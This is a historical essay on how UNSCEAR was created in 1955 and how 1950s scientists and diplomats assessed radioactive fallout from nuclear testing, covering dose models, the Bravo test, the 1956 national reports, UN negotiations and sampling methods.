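# UNSCEAR and the official assessment of radioactive fallout, with its lessons for scientific reports on AI risk

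## Fallout and the dispute over nuclear testing, 1954 to 1956

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or the Committee) reviews scientific findings on radiation for the world's governments. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the open air and people in many countries feared the radioactive dust, or fallout, that came down afterwards. The Committee published its first report in August 1958. It is still worth asking whether that report calmed the controversy or gave opponents of testing a better case, especially now that governments commission scientific reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The controversy grew rapidly after one explosion in March 1954, but understanding it requires a little physics and biology.

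### How a bomb spreads its debris

A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into radioactive fragments called fission products. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb also fuses light atoms, which leaves little such debris. But the big bombs of 1954 drew much of their energy from splitting uranium, so they produced large amounts of radioactive debris.

Where the fission products land depends mostly on the height and size of the burst. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, explained the effect of height in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1955). If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil or coral, the fission products condense on the grains, and the heavier grains drop within hours while still intensely radioactive. If the fireball stays clear of the ground, the products condense on tiny particles that may drift around the world for months and lose most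 of their radioactivity on the way.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) summarised for the White House that year's findings by American meteorologists, who estimated that a surface burst drops 70 to 80 per cent of its lasting radioactivity nearby, which for a large weapon can mean 300 miles or more away. How high the cloud rises depends on the size of the weapon. The cloud from a kiloton weapon (thousands of tons of TNT) stays in the lower atmosphere, where most of the fine material comes down within about three weeks, much of it with rain, in a band around the latitude of the test. A megaton weapon (millions of tons) pushes its cloud into the stratosphere, above the weather. The meteorologists thought debris stayed there for ten years on average, give or take five, while the commission preferred an estimate of five. On either estimate, debris from a megaton test would keep falling for years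 on countries that had no part in it.

A delay like that kills off the short-lived products, such as iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland but loses half its activity every eight days. Three longer-lived substances caused most of the worry about worldwide fallout:

- Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves like calcium. It passes from soil to grass to milk to bone, where it irradiates the bone and the marrow inside it.
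- Caesium-137 lasts about as long but behaves like potassium, so it spreads through the soft tissues. Its decay gives off penetrating gamma rays, which reach the reproductive organs from inside the body and from the ground.
- Carbon-14 is not a fission product at all. Neutrons from the bomb make it out of nitrogen in the air, and it enters every living thing. The yearly dose is minute, but the half-life is about 5,700 years, so a great many generations receive it.

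### Doses, and two assumptions about small ones

Scientists of the 1950s measured radiation in three units. The roentgen measures X-rays or gamma rays by the electric charge they release in air. The rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and the rem adjusts the rad for how damaging the type of radiation is (1 rem is 0.01 sievert in today's units). For gamma rays on soft tissue, the three units give nearly the same number. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's 1955 account, 25 roentgens in a short time temporarily alters the blood, 100 may bring on nausea, and 500 over a day and a half would threaten the lives of about half the people who received it.

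Radiation can have somatic effects, such as leukaemia, which harm the exposed person, and genetic effects, which harm descendants through mutations in the cells that become eggs and sperm. Assessors therefore worked with two doses, the marrow dose for leukaemia and the gonad dose for genetic harm. They usually compared both with natural background, the radiation everyone gets from cosmic rays, rocks and their own bodies.

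Experts have held two views of what a dose far below these levels does. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how early experts on radiation protection borrowed the threshold assumption, that doses below a certain level do no harm, from industrial toxicology. The first US government standard, from 1936, put this "tolerance dose" at 0.1 roentgen a day. The geneticist H. J. Muller had already shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and geneticists came to think that the number of mutations was proportional to the total dose. In 1946 the American standard-setters began to write "permissible" instead of "tolerance", implicitly admitting that nobody could certify a safe level. The rival view, the linear non-threshold assumption, is that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

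At high doses the choice hardly matters. It matters enormously when a very large population gets a very small dose. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 100 rem kills one person in a hundred, and that 3 billion people receive 0.1 rem each:

- Linear non-threshold: 3 billion × 0.1 rem × 1 death per 10,000 rem = 30,000 deaths.
- Threshold, anywhere above 0.1 rem: no deaths.

On the first line, each person's risk is one in 100,000, which adds up to 30,000 deaths. An official who calls the risk tiny and a critic who cites the deaths are both telling the truth.

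Counting the victims could not settle the dispute, because nobody could identify them. American geneticists illustrated the problem in 1956. If 10,000 people each received 200 roentgens, perhaps 100 of their children would be seriously handicapped as a result, and a statistical study could trace the cause. If every American received 1 roentgen, several thousand children would be handicapped, but a study could not detect the increase among 100 million births.

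### Bravo and the reassurances

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered as a UN trust territory. The yield was about 15 megatons, more than twice what the designers expected. The high-altitude wind shifted, and the debris missed the rafts put out to measure it. About eight hours later it fell as a fine, snow-like powder some 160 miles downwind. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that it contaminated a cigar-shaped strip about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide, and that survival across some 7,000 square miles might have depended on leaving or taking shelter. The map of the fallout was partly guesswork, because the commission had readings from only 25 points on five atolls. Those readings varied greatly over short distances. In 36 hours the north-western part of Rongelap Atoll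 received 2,300 roentgens, while the inhabited part farther south received 150.

The fallout injured Marshallese, American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations against further tests. Letters that Smith (1954), then Acting Secretary of State, passed to the Atomic Energy Commission show that in July the UN's Trusteeship Council tacitly approved continued testing by nine votes to three. It rejected a Soviet call to stop and an Indian request for a World Court opinion on whether the tests were legal. The American delegate warned his government that even close allies might not support it after a second such accident.

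India had already gone further. On 2 April 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on tests in a statement on the hydrogen bomb to the House of the People (*Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He argued partly that nobody yet knew how long the bomb's effects lasted or whether air and water were their only carriers (Government of India, 1954). India sent his statement to the UN Disarmament Commission (1954) on 8 April. The proposal covered only hydrogen bomb tests, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, pointed out in Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

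Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, tried to reassure the public in 1954 by declaring that the fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". Lindee and colleagues treat this statement as the best-known exaggeration of the period. The commission published a fuller account on 15 February 1955, almost a year after Bravo. It was frank, even frightening, about local fallout, because the commission wanted Americans to prepare for an attack, but reassuring about worldwide fallout. The commission wrote that strontium-90 in the soil would have to increase many thousand times before anyone noticed an effect on humans. It also wrote that all the tests so far had given Americans about 0.1 roentgen, roughly the dose from one chest X-ray and a hundredth of the dose from natural radiation over a person's reproductive years. It conceded "a rather wide range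 of admissible opinion" on heredity but reported that its advisers expected no serious damage.

The word "noticed" weakens that statement, because on the linear assumption a population can suffer real harm that no one will ever notice, as the geneticists' comparison shows. The figure of a hundredth was also low. It implies a natural dose of about 10 roentgens, but a year later American scientists put the natural dose at 4.3 roentgens over 30 years, which would make the fallout share more than 2 per cent.

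Critics made their own estimates of the harm. A week after the commission's account appeared, the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker told the Commons that the American geneticist A. H. Sturtevant had estimated that 1,800 babies had been born with some defect because of the tests (Hansard, 1955). Even if Sturtevant was exactly right, no survey would have confirmed his estimate, because the world then had close to 100 million births a year. The commission could still have said that it found nothing alarming in its data.

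*FAS Proposes Study* (1955), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how bitter the dispute had become by March 1955. Two medical scientists in Colorado warned that public health officials could no longer ignore fallout from the Nevada tests, and the state's governor, a former member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, said they ought to be arrested. A newspaper columnist suggested that talk of genetic damage served Communist propaganda. The federation wanted a UN commission to measure the contamination, gather opinion on the biological effects and agree on a "danger threshold". The request for a threshold was a little odd, since many of the relevant experts believed that none existed for genetic harm.

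### The two national reports of June 1956

Governments and scientific academies moved faster than the United Nations. In Britain the Labour MP Edith Summerskill had called for an international conference of scientists. She recalled in Hansard (1956) that the prime minister instead announced a review by the Medical Research Council under its secretary, Sir Harold Himsworth. In the United States the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, used money from the Rockefeller Foundation to bring together about 100 scientists. Its president, Detlev Bronk, told them to leave nuclear war aside and consider peacetime uses and weapons tests. The Academy presented its findings to the press on 12 June 1956. The British report dates from the same day, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1956).

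The main figures below are in roentgens (r) to the reproductive organs, except those for strontium. The British doubling dose comes from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1958), and most of the other British figures come from the Atomic Energy Commission's summary.

| | US National Academy of Sciences | British Medical Research Council |
|---|---|---|
| Natural background over 30 years | 4.3 r | about 3 r (implied by the next row) |
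| Fallout over 30 years if tests went on at the recent rate | 0.1 r, within a range of 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.026 r, or 0.9% of background |
| Medical X-rays | about 3 r over 30 years, or 70% of background | about 22% of background |
| Dose that would double the mutation rate | 5 to 150 r, probably 30 to 80 | probably 30 to 80 r |
| Ceiling proposed for the average person's man-made dose | 10 r by age 30 | twice natural background |
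| Strontium-90 | no current threat, but could become one if contamination rose substantially | no detectable harm at present levels; possible harm to a few people, within living memory, if testing grew |

The agreement on the doubling dose is less impressive than it looks, because both groups had to extrapolate from much the same data on flies and mice. The fallout estimates were also uncertain. For weapons already exploded, the British scientists first calculated the dose to a person who stayed outdoors day and night for 50 years, about 0.035 roentgen. They then divided by three for weathering and by seven for time spent indoors, which gave 0.001 to 0.002 roentgen. The Academy gave a range of 0.02 to 0.5 roentgen, openly acknowledging that its estimate might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

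The Academy's committee agreed unanimously that all radiation to the reproductive cells does genetic harm, in proportion to the total dose. Its ceiling of 10 roentgens was a compromise with the needs of medicine and industry, and the geneticists called it reasonable but expressly not harmless. They estimated that 10 roentgens to every American would add about 50,000 children with inherited defects to the next 100 million births. At the same rate, the 0.1 roentgen from continued testing would add about 500.

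The scientists reasoned differently about somatic harm. The Academy's pathologists would have accepted a strontium burden across the whole population of one tenth the limit for industrial workers. That meant about 20 rep in a lifetime (the rep was an older unit, close to the rad), and nobody had reported bone tumours below 1,500 rep. Their reasoning assumed, or nearly assumed, that doses below some threshold do no harm. The British scientists found raised leukaemia rates among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and among patients who had received X-ray treatment to the spine, but they could not say how small a dose would have the same effect. The National Academy of Sciences (1956) similarly admitted in its draft press release that nobody knew what minimum dose, "if any", would noticeably shorten life if very large numbers of people received it.

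Both sides of the dispute over testing could find support in the reports. The draft release stated that testing had not raised worldwide radiation to dangerous levels and would not do so if it continued at the past rate. The Atomic Energy Commission told the White House that the Academy's work was "totally reassuring as regards nuclear weapons testing" and contained no major data that the commission did not already have. It also misreported the geneticists as expecting no serious consequences below 10 roentgens. The Department of State sent this reading to every American embassy as its *Critique of the Report of the National Academy of Sciences* (1956). In London, The Spectator's editorial *Risks from Radiation* (1956) called the British report reassuring only "in a limited sense" and said its main point was the strontium-90 building up in human bone.

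Despite its confidence, the commission was unwilling to let the public see raw numbers. That spring, Norwegian defence scientists had found radioactivity in snow and rain, and American analysts later measured strontium-90 in the worst snow sample at a thirtieth of the recommended limit for the general population. The commission described the matter to the White House as a problem of "public relations". The agencies involved feared a panic, and the Norwegians had asked the Americans to keep the results confidential until Norway released them.

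The two reports did not end the argument among scientists. The Federation of American Scientists had asked for a UN study, and in September 1957 one of its committees was still trying to reconcile what the subtitle of its report, *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), called "divergent views".

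## What the committee was asked to do, and by whom

By the time the two national reports came out in June 1956, the United Nations already had a committee on radiation. The United States had proposed the idea a year earlier. On 21 June 1955 the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, told an anniversary meeting in San Francisco that his government would bring a plan to the next General Assembly for the UN to receive and assemble countries' radiation measurements and the results of their health research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ike* (1955), Lodge repeated the Atomic Energy Commission's view that bomb testing "is not a threat to human health". He hoped that regular publication of the data would calm unjustified fears and correct sensational stories.

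So Lodge announced an inquiry and its main finding in the same speech. His plan was also very modest. He proposed collecting figures, which is mostly clerical work, and did not propose that anyone judge what they meant. The federation welcomed the plan the next day, but it wanted an international panel of competent scientists to evaluate the data, because it thought the results would not be widely accepted otherwise. Diplomats spent much of the autumn arguing over whether to have such a panel evaluate the data or only to collect it.

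### Why the Americans proposed it

Lodge was not the first to suggest a UN study. The federation had done so in March, and Frederick Payne, a Republican senator from Maine, had introduced a resolution for one in April. On 10 May the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, announced that Sweden would propose one too, possibly with Norway and Denmark. The 29 Asian and African states that met at Bandung in Indonesia that spring had gone further and appealed for a suspension of tests.

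The UN was therefore going to discuss fallout whatever the Americans did, and the government that writes the first draft usually chooses its terms. The timing fits what is known of the private discussions, though by itself it does not prove that Lodge reasoned this way. The State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists a personal, secret letter from Lodge to the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, and a secret conversation at the American mission in New York on 20 May, ten days after the Swedish announcement. Page references in the *Index* to the same volume suggest that both concerned a UN resolution on radiation, and that Dulles and Strauss were already involved.

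The Americans did not need the UN to get a scientific review. Strauss (1955) had told President Eisenhower on 18 March that the National Academy's study was under way. A UN committee could offer the agreement of foreign scientists, which the Academy could not.

Lodge also had firm views on which foreigners he wanted to deal with. William Hall, in *Memorandum for the Files*, recorded a conversation on 10 May between Lodge and another American ambassador about seats on the governing body of the planned International Atomic Energy Agency. Lodge complained of difficulties with V. K. Krishna Menon, who spoke for India at the UN. Lodge was willing to see India on the board if someone made clear to Nehru that the Americans would expect him to send a scientist. He recommended Brazil as a member that "could be counted on to support the U.S." The conversation concerned a different body, but that autumn's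 draft resolution on radiation provided for one scientist from each country and listed both India and Brazil as members.

Lodge also expected a propaganda fight. In a letter to Dulles about overdue American promises to protect people from atomic experiments, he wrote that the United States had to confront the kind of attacks "the Soviets and Indians will make" directly. Some members of Congress had similar views. *Atom Fallout Dangers* (1955), a report from Washington in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described Senator John Sparkman of Alabama's argument that a resolution for an international fallout commission would give Eisenhower a psychological weapon against Soviet moves at the July summit in Geneva.

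Historians have inferred that another motive was to delay a test ban. In public, the American delegates said they wanted to increase knowledge, share it more widely in language everyone could understand, and win public acceptance of the peaceful atom.

### Two items on one agenda

The Assembly combined two requests as parts (a) and (b) of a single agenda item. The American part, whose title did not mention bombs, concerned the "co-ordination of information" on how atomic radiation affects health and safety. The Indian part concerned the "dissemination" of information on radiation and on "the effects of experimental explosions of thermo-nuclear bombs".

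The item went first to the First Committee, which handles political and security questions and includes every member state. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) records a disagreement among delegates about whether to treat radiation from bombs as a separate subject. Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet Union said that radiation from explosions and radiation from peaceful uses were as different as a hurricane and a fan. Sir Pierson Dixon of Britain saw no reason to treat them differently, because a mutation caused by a reactor mattered as much as one caused by fallout.

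Dixon had the stronger biological argument, since a given dose to the reproductive organs does about the same damage whatever its source. Kuznetsov had a point about control, because a hospital can switch off an X-ray machine but nobody can retrieve fallout once it is in the air. Neither man spelled out that a study of all radiation would present fallout next to X-rays and natural background, both of which were far larger. The Atomic Energy Commission had used that comparison to reassure Americans.

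The American memorandum supporting the item stated that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing" did not threaten health, and other delegates had argued that people already lived in a sea of radiation. Menon objected to the comparison with natural radiation. He said that human beings had adapted to the natural level, so an increase might be disastrous, much as a small change in body temperature can mean illness. The analogy is poor, because the body regulates its temperature but not its background radiation. His other argument, that there was no threshold dose below which radiation caused no mutations, was stronger.

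The sponsors were unsure of the numbers. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), Sir Percy Spender of Australia estimated that medical X-rays might give people in a country with advanced health services about 0.5 roentgen in thirty years. Seven months later the National Academy put the American figure at about 3 roentgens. Spender saw no apparent cause for alarm but thought it hardly justifiable to accept that conclusion without discussion. He wanted a worldwide programme of measurement, if only to give later generations a baseline, and thought it might take a hundred years to assess the genetic effects.

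### The rival drafts

Eight countries, including Australia, sponsored the main draft resolution, L.138. India proposed amendments in L.139 and the Soviet Union in L.140. The table compares the three texts on the four main points of dispute.

| | Eight-power draft | Indian amendments | Soviet amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could supply data | Members of the UN or of its specialised agencies | Anyone | Any state |
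| Who would sit | Eleven countries | Add Egypt and Mexico | Add the People's Republic of China and Romania |
| Role of the Secretary-General | Assist the committee | Convene it, work jointly with it and issue its information | Work closely with it, as an organ of the UN |
| Position on bomb tests | None | None | Call for a ban on nuclear weapons, with an end to tests as the first step |

India's delegate, Menon, made a point of not asking for a halt to testing, which is surprising because Nehru had called for a standstill the year before. But Menon did support an amendment from Indonesia and Syria, L.141, which from his description did ask for a halt. Dixon answered that military questions were out of place in the debate, and Brazil's delegate regretted the efforts to drag disarmament into it. Kuznetsov thought disarmament and radioactivity were inseparable because he considered test explosions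 the chief source of radioactivity. The final resolution included none of these proposals on testing.

The clause on data was about China. The Nationalist government on Taiwan held China's seat at the UN, so a rule that only members could send in data excluded the mainland. Menon said that radiation was no more a matter for diplomatic recognition than the weather or epidemics. Kuznetsov added that the committee would learn nothing about a vast area of the world. Dixon still insisted that this was to be a UN inquiry and had to respect the UN's decisions about who represented whom.

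Dixon's firmest stand, on evaluation, mattered most in determining what kind of report the committee could produce. India wanted the committee to collectively evaluate the reports it received. Dixon said that even geneticists from a single country found it extraordinarily hard to agree, so the first task was to gather the facts. The committee could judge on strictly scientific grounds how useful each report was.

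Suppose one national study found leukaemia after small doses and another found none. Dixon's plan would have let the committee call both studies competent and stop there, whereas India's would have required the members to decide together what the studies implied. Dixon had some reason to be cautious, but a committee that only judged the quality of studies would have been of little use to a government that wanted to know whether fallout was dangerous.

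India gave way on the Secretary-General's role after he explained in a working paper that a request for his help would be enough. The Soviet Union also wanted the committee to collect information on protection from radiation and on the treatment of radiation sickness. The British thought this would duplicate the work of the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office. The Soviet proposal failed, although Kuznetsov pointed out that other bodies were already studying radiation too and that nobody had treated this as an objection to the committee.

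### From eleven seats to fifteen

The original eleven members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Japan needed a special invitation because it was not yet a member of the UN. Brazil's delegate said his country had qualified automatically because it already sat on the committee that advised the Secretary-General on the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, so Lodge's good opinion of Brazil may not be why it was included.

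Menon warned against an "oligarchy in the field of atomic energy". He argued that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best judges of the facts, implying that the governments exploding the bombs should not be the only judges. The British and Americans replied that the members had to be experts and that a larger committee would be unwieldy. Argentina had complained that there was no Spanish-speaking member, and Dixon suggested that a member could bring in advisers from neighbouring countries, as the Danes had proposed for Scandinavia.

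This did not satisfy the Latin Americans. On Friday 4 November, Ecuador proposed an amendment, L.142, on behalf of twenty Latin American countries, to add Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt. The sponsors complained that the English-speaking countries would have four seats while their own region had one. Brazil, which Lodge had thought he could count on, was among the sponsors. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he deeply regretted having to oppose them.

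His opposition did not last. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955) records that the First Committee adopted its draft on Monday 7 November, and by then the proposed scientific committee had fifteen members. The vote was unanimous. He most likely gave way because twenty countries made up a third of the UN's membership at the time.

India got both countries it had asked for, though through another group's amendment. The Soviet Union got neither of its candidates, so the communist states still had two places, now out of fifteen instead of eleven. The United States had defence treaties with nine of the other fourteen members, counting the Rio pact, which covered the Americas. Only Egypt, India and Sweden belonged to neither camp. The Americans therefore started with a majority on any question that divided the blocs, although a treaty did not determine how a scientist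 would interpret strontium measurements.

### Resolution 913 (X)

The whole Assembly took up the draft on 3 December 1955. Menon tried once more to open the committee to data from anywhere. He proposed that it work with whatever information was "furnished to it", and that the UN be able to distribute the results without restriction. According to the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), he insisted that he had no political motive and asked opponents at least to abstain. Wadsworth replied that, whatever the motive, the amendments would reopen political issues the Assembly had already decided. The Assembly rejected the first amendment by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions, and the second by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions. It then adopted the resolution without a vote.

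Under its second paragraph, the committee was to:

- receive and assemble reports on radiation levels in the environment and on research into the effects of radiation, from members of the UN or its agencies;
- recommend uniform methods for collecting samples and counting radiation;
- compile the reports on radiation levels;
- review the national research reports and evaluate how useful each one was;
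- report on its progress every year and, by 1 July 1958, produce a summary of the evidence with its evaluations and suggestions for further research;
- pass its documents to the Secretary-General, who would publish them and distribute them to the same group of states.

India was partly responsible for the yearly report. Under the original draft, the committee would have reported only "if appropriate", but the sponsors agreed to delete those words. In the remaining paragraphs the Assembly arranged for the Secretary-General's help, called on everyone concerned to make reports and data available, and dealt with the invitation to Japan.

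The committee could recommend standard ways to measure radiation, but it had no authority to say how much was safe. That was the job of national authorities and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of specialists that recommended exposure limits. The Assembly also did not ask the committee to advise on policy, on tests or anything else. The wording on evaluation followed Dixon's view. But nobody had settled how much interpretation a "summary" could include, and fifteen scientists summarising evidence on fallout would find it hard to avoid saying what they thought it showed.

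Delegates who voted for the resolution expected different things from it. Colombia's representative, who presented it, spoke of showing mankind the disasters that careless atomic explosions might cause. Dixon wanted to establish the facts in a field "particularly vulnerable to speculation". Kuznetsov supported the resolution as useful but listed its faults, the first being that the Assembly had taken no stand on ending tests.

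The committee's ties to governments also showed in a small dispute over travel money. The Assembly's budget committee had agreed to pay the members' travel and living expenses, estimated at $43,000, but the British and Americans objected. Wadsworth argued that UN payments would make the scientists look like the Secretary-General's advisers or like experts serving in a personal capacity. He said they were neither, because governments would choose them and they would represent those governments. A month earlier he had told the First Committee that scientific effectiveness must be the chief concern. The two statements are consistent, but they put the members in an awkward position, since the American scientist would be helping to assess the fallout from American bombs as the American government's representative.

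Carlos Romulo of the Philippines thought the UN could run its own monitoring stations where there were gaps in the data, and that the nuclear powers could invite the committee to watch their tests on a reciprocal basis. These ideas might have made the committee less dependent on its members. For the sake of harmony, he did not formally propose the first, and the second went no further than a speech. The committee therefore began without instruments or stations of its own and had to rely on the measurements governments chose to send.

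## Where the committee's data came from

The Committee worked from written reports that governments sent it on fallout, natural radiation, X-rays and laboratory experiments. More than 200 arrived in the two years it spent preparing its own report. Ray Appleyard, the Committee's secretary, explained in a personal article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1959 that the members compared these reports with the published scientific literature. This gave them at least some check on what a government had chosen to send.

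### The sessions and the secretariat

The Committee's first session opened at UN headquarters on 14 March 1956, according to its first yearly report, *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations* (United Nations, 1956). The US government wanted the session to attract as little attention as possible. Hirsch (1956) briefed the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated American national security policy, that same day. His *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 2h.b* said that the meetings would be closed and would probably cover only organisation. The American mission was issuing no statements. Hirsch expected "unfriendly sources" to raise the dangers of further tests and the question of fallout reports from Communist China, and the US Information Agency had prepared a note on handling both subjects in the news.

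Four more sessions followed, one of them planned for Geneva. The members first discussed the scope of their work and some pressing technical questions, then the form and drafting of the final report. The Committee sent that report to the Secretary-General on 13 June 1958, according to a later United Nations document. India had helped to obtain a yearly report, but the Committee decided to save all its substantive conclusions for 1958. Appleyard gives a scientific reason for this in an IAEA article. The members had to study the biology of leukaemia and mutation before they could tell which tissues to calculate doses for, and they needed the biology again to estimate the effects of those doses.

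The committee met only about twice a year and could not keep up with 200 reports, so from the middle of 1956 a few scientists stayed at headquarters to prepare the material. Many of them belonged to national delegations and gave up about a year of their own research. The secretariat was therefore not really separate from the governments, since some of the people preparing the evidence came from delegations whose governments had supplied it.

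The Committee kept formal records of very few meetings, mostly those for electing officers, fixing dates and adopting texts that members had already agreed. It did its scientific work in closed groups that took no official minutes and sometimes gave the full Committee no summary. Appleyard thought such a group needed a hard problem, a good chairman, a blackboard and plenty of chalk. Whoever knew most about the day's problem attended, so the membership could change daily.

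He also wrote that biologists and physicists disagreed more often than scientists from different countries did. This is plausible, because closed meetings let a delegate concede a point without embarrassing his government. But Appleyard was describing his own committee while he was its secretary, and the groups left no minutes to confirm his account. The countries' permanent missions to the UN could also advise their scientists, according to Appleyard on how to keep the discussion scientific. The British representative had an informal panel of advisers as well. The panel's papers are listed in *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, a Wellcome Collection catalogue entry for the papers of Professor W. V. Mayneord.

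### Catching fallout

Many of the fallout figures came from sheets of gummed film, a sticky material that holds the dust that lands on it. Someone at each station changed the film at the same time every day and posted it to the Atomic Energy Commission's Health and Safety Laboratory in New York, where staff measured its radioactivity. Most stations put out two films in case one got lost. Because the method was so simple, the Americans could use it almost anywhere. One of their submissions to the Committee drew on daily samples from 26 stations in the United States and 62 elsewhere, up to September 1955.

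The laboratory compared film with high-walled pots for 84 weeks and found that the film collected about 63 per cent as much radioactivity. Staff assumed that the pots caught all the fallout, so they multiplied the film readings by 1.6 (1 divided by 0.63). That correction was reasonable for a temperate climate with moderate rain. But film could miss far more of the fallout where much of it came down with snow, so the method was least reliable in places such as northern Canada and Scandinavia.

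Strontium-90 posed a more basic problem. The laboratory measured the total activity of all the fission products on a film and then calculated how much came from strontium-90. That calculation depends on the age of the debris, because short-lived products dominate fresh debris and strontium-90's share grows as they decay. The calculation is manageable after a single explosion, but by the later 1950s three countries were testing, and debris of several ages could land on one film. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958), a compilation by the New York laboratory, calls the interpretation of such mixtures "very difficult". For samples collected since 1954, the compilers tried to use only results from chemical analysis.

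That analysis depended on the laboratory's stainless-steel collecting pots, which had an opening of about one square foot and stood outside for a month, catching both dry dust and rain. Chemists then separated the strontium from the rest of the sample and measured its radioactivity. The laboratory placed the first pot in New York at the start of 1954. By 1958 the network had 13 stations in the continental United States and 17 elsewhere, though not all 30 had sent samples in time for the compilation.

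The amounts were tiny. American scientists reported soil deposits in millicuries per square mile. At one millicurie of strontium-90 per square mile, a one-square-foot pot collects enough to produce about 80 atomic decays a minute. Measuring so little takes careful chemistry, good counters and repeated checks, so results arrive late. The gummed-film totals in the commission's compilation of October 1958 stop at June 1957. Anyone assessing fallout in early 1958 therefore worked partly with old figures while the tests went on.

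The pots measured how fast fallout was arriving. Scientists analysed soil to find out how much had accumulated, since one good sample contained the strontium-90 that had come down since testing began. But soil analysis was very slow, and results could vary with the site chosen, so it was better for a broad picture of the world than for local detail.

The Committee needed figures for both the total deposit of strontium-90 and the current rate of fallout because strontium gets into plants in two ways. Roots take up strontium that has accumulated in the soil, while leaves catch what is currently falling. If most of the strontium in milk came through the leaves, contamination would drop fairly soon after the fallout stopped, but if most came through the roots, it would last for decades.

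The stations' locations also mattered. Appleyard wrote that, until the Committee did the calculation, many people had not realised that strontium-90 deposits peaked at much the same latitudes as the human population. This overlap doubled every estimate of the worldwide risk.

### Milk and bone

Laboratories measured strontium-90 in food because ground deposits alone could not show how much people would absorb. Milk was especially useful because children drank a lot of it and dairies pooled the output of many farms. The American compilation includes monthly figures for liquid milk in New York City and for powdered milk from plants in New York State, Wisconsin and North Dakota. The scientists tested how misleading single samples could be by collecting milk from six Wisconsin farms on one day in August 1957 and by taking repeated samples from a single day's production at a drying plant.

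These checks could not reveal whether small groups of people were getting far more strontium than average. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that sampling ought to look for such groups, but said it had lacked the facilities to do this extensively. The gap hardly affected estimates of the number of victims under the linear assumption, because those depend only on the average dose and the size of the population. But it was serious if there was a threshold, since a few people could be above it while the average was well below.

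Human bone gave the most direct evidence of strontium-90 in the body, but it was hard to obtain because laboratories depended mainly on samples from people who had died. Children's bones were particularly informative because a growing skeleton takes in strontium from the current diet, while most of an adult's skeleton had formed before the large tests. Scientists at the University of Chicago analysed infant bone, and American laboratories also measured strontium-90 in teeth and urine.

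Caesium-137 was easier to study because a detector could pick up its gamma rays from living people. A British submission for 1956 and 1957 reported an average caesium-137 level of about 34 micromicrocuries (millionths of a millionth of a curie) per gram of potassium in the body. A similar survey in the United States found little difference between regions.

### Making the laboratories agree

A few countries had monitored fallout for several years before the Committee existed, and others began only afterwards. The American compilation describes the groups in the field as working "at widely varied levels of technical competence". Two countries might therefore report different levels of fallout simply because one used film and the other used pots, or because one laboratory lost some strontium during chemical analysis.

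The General Assembly had asked the Committee to recommend uniform methods. Much of the practical help came from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which gave the Committee its data, helped to train laboratory staff and supplied standard materials for comparing analyses. The principle is simple. Suppose a laboratory receives a material containing 10 units of strontium-90 and its own analysis finds 8. It knows that its method is missing a fifth of the strontium, and it can correct either the method or the results. (The numbers are invented.)

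The World Meteorological Organization commented on how to collect and analyse samples, and wanted meteorologists to help choose the sites. In November 1957 it sent the Committee a letter about an interim international reference gauge for rain and snow. The choice of gauge mattered because a gauge that misses some of the rain also misses the fallout in it.

American help made the results easier to compare, but it also made other countries dependent on American standards. If a standard was 10 per cent wrong, every laboratory that relied on it could be wrong by the same amount, and their agreement would look like confirmation. There is no sign that this happened. British scientists at Harwell did their own analyses, and the American compilers found that the British results generally agreed with the American and Canadian ones. That is fairly good evidence that the Western figures were not grossly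 wrong. In their introduction, the compilers do not make the same comparison with Soviet data.

### Fallout as intelligence

The testing states had practical reasons to collect fallout long before the public worried about it. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) traces the monitoring networks to military surveillance by the superpowers in the late 1940s. The American commission needed intelligence on the Soviet programme, so by 1948 it was cooperating with Britain and Canada in geophysics and meteorology, despite a 1946 law against sharing nuclear information with other countries.

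Fallout measurements that were useful to health scientists could also be useful to intelligence agencies. A nuclear explosion produces both strontium-89 and strontium-90. Strontium-89 loses half its activity in about 50 days, while strontium-90 hardly changes over that time. If the ratio of strontium-89 to strontium-90 has fallen to a quarter of its value in fresh debris, the debris is about 100 days old. Knowing the age helps a health scientist work out whether rain is bringing down recent debris or older material from the stratosphere, and it helps an intelligence officer estimate the date of a secret test.

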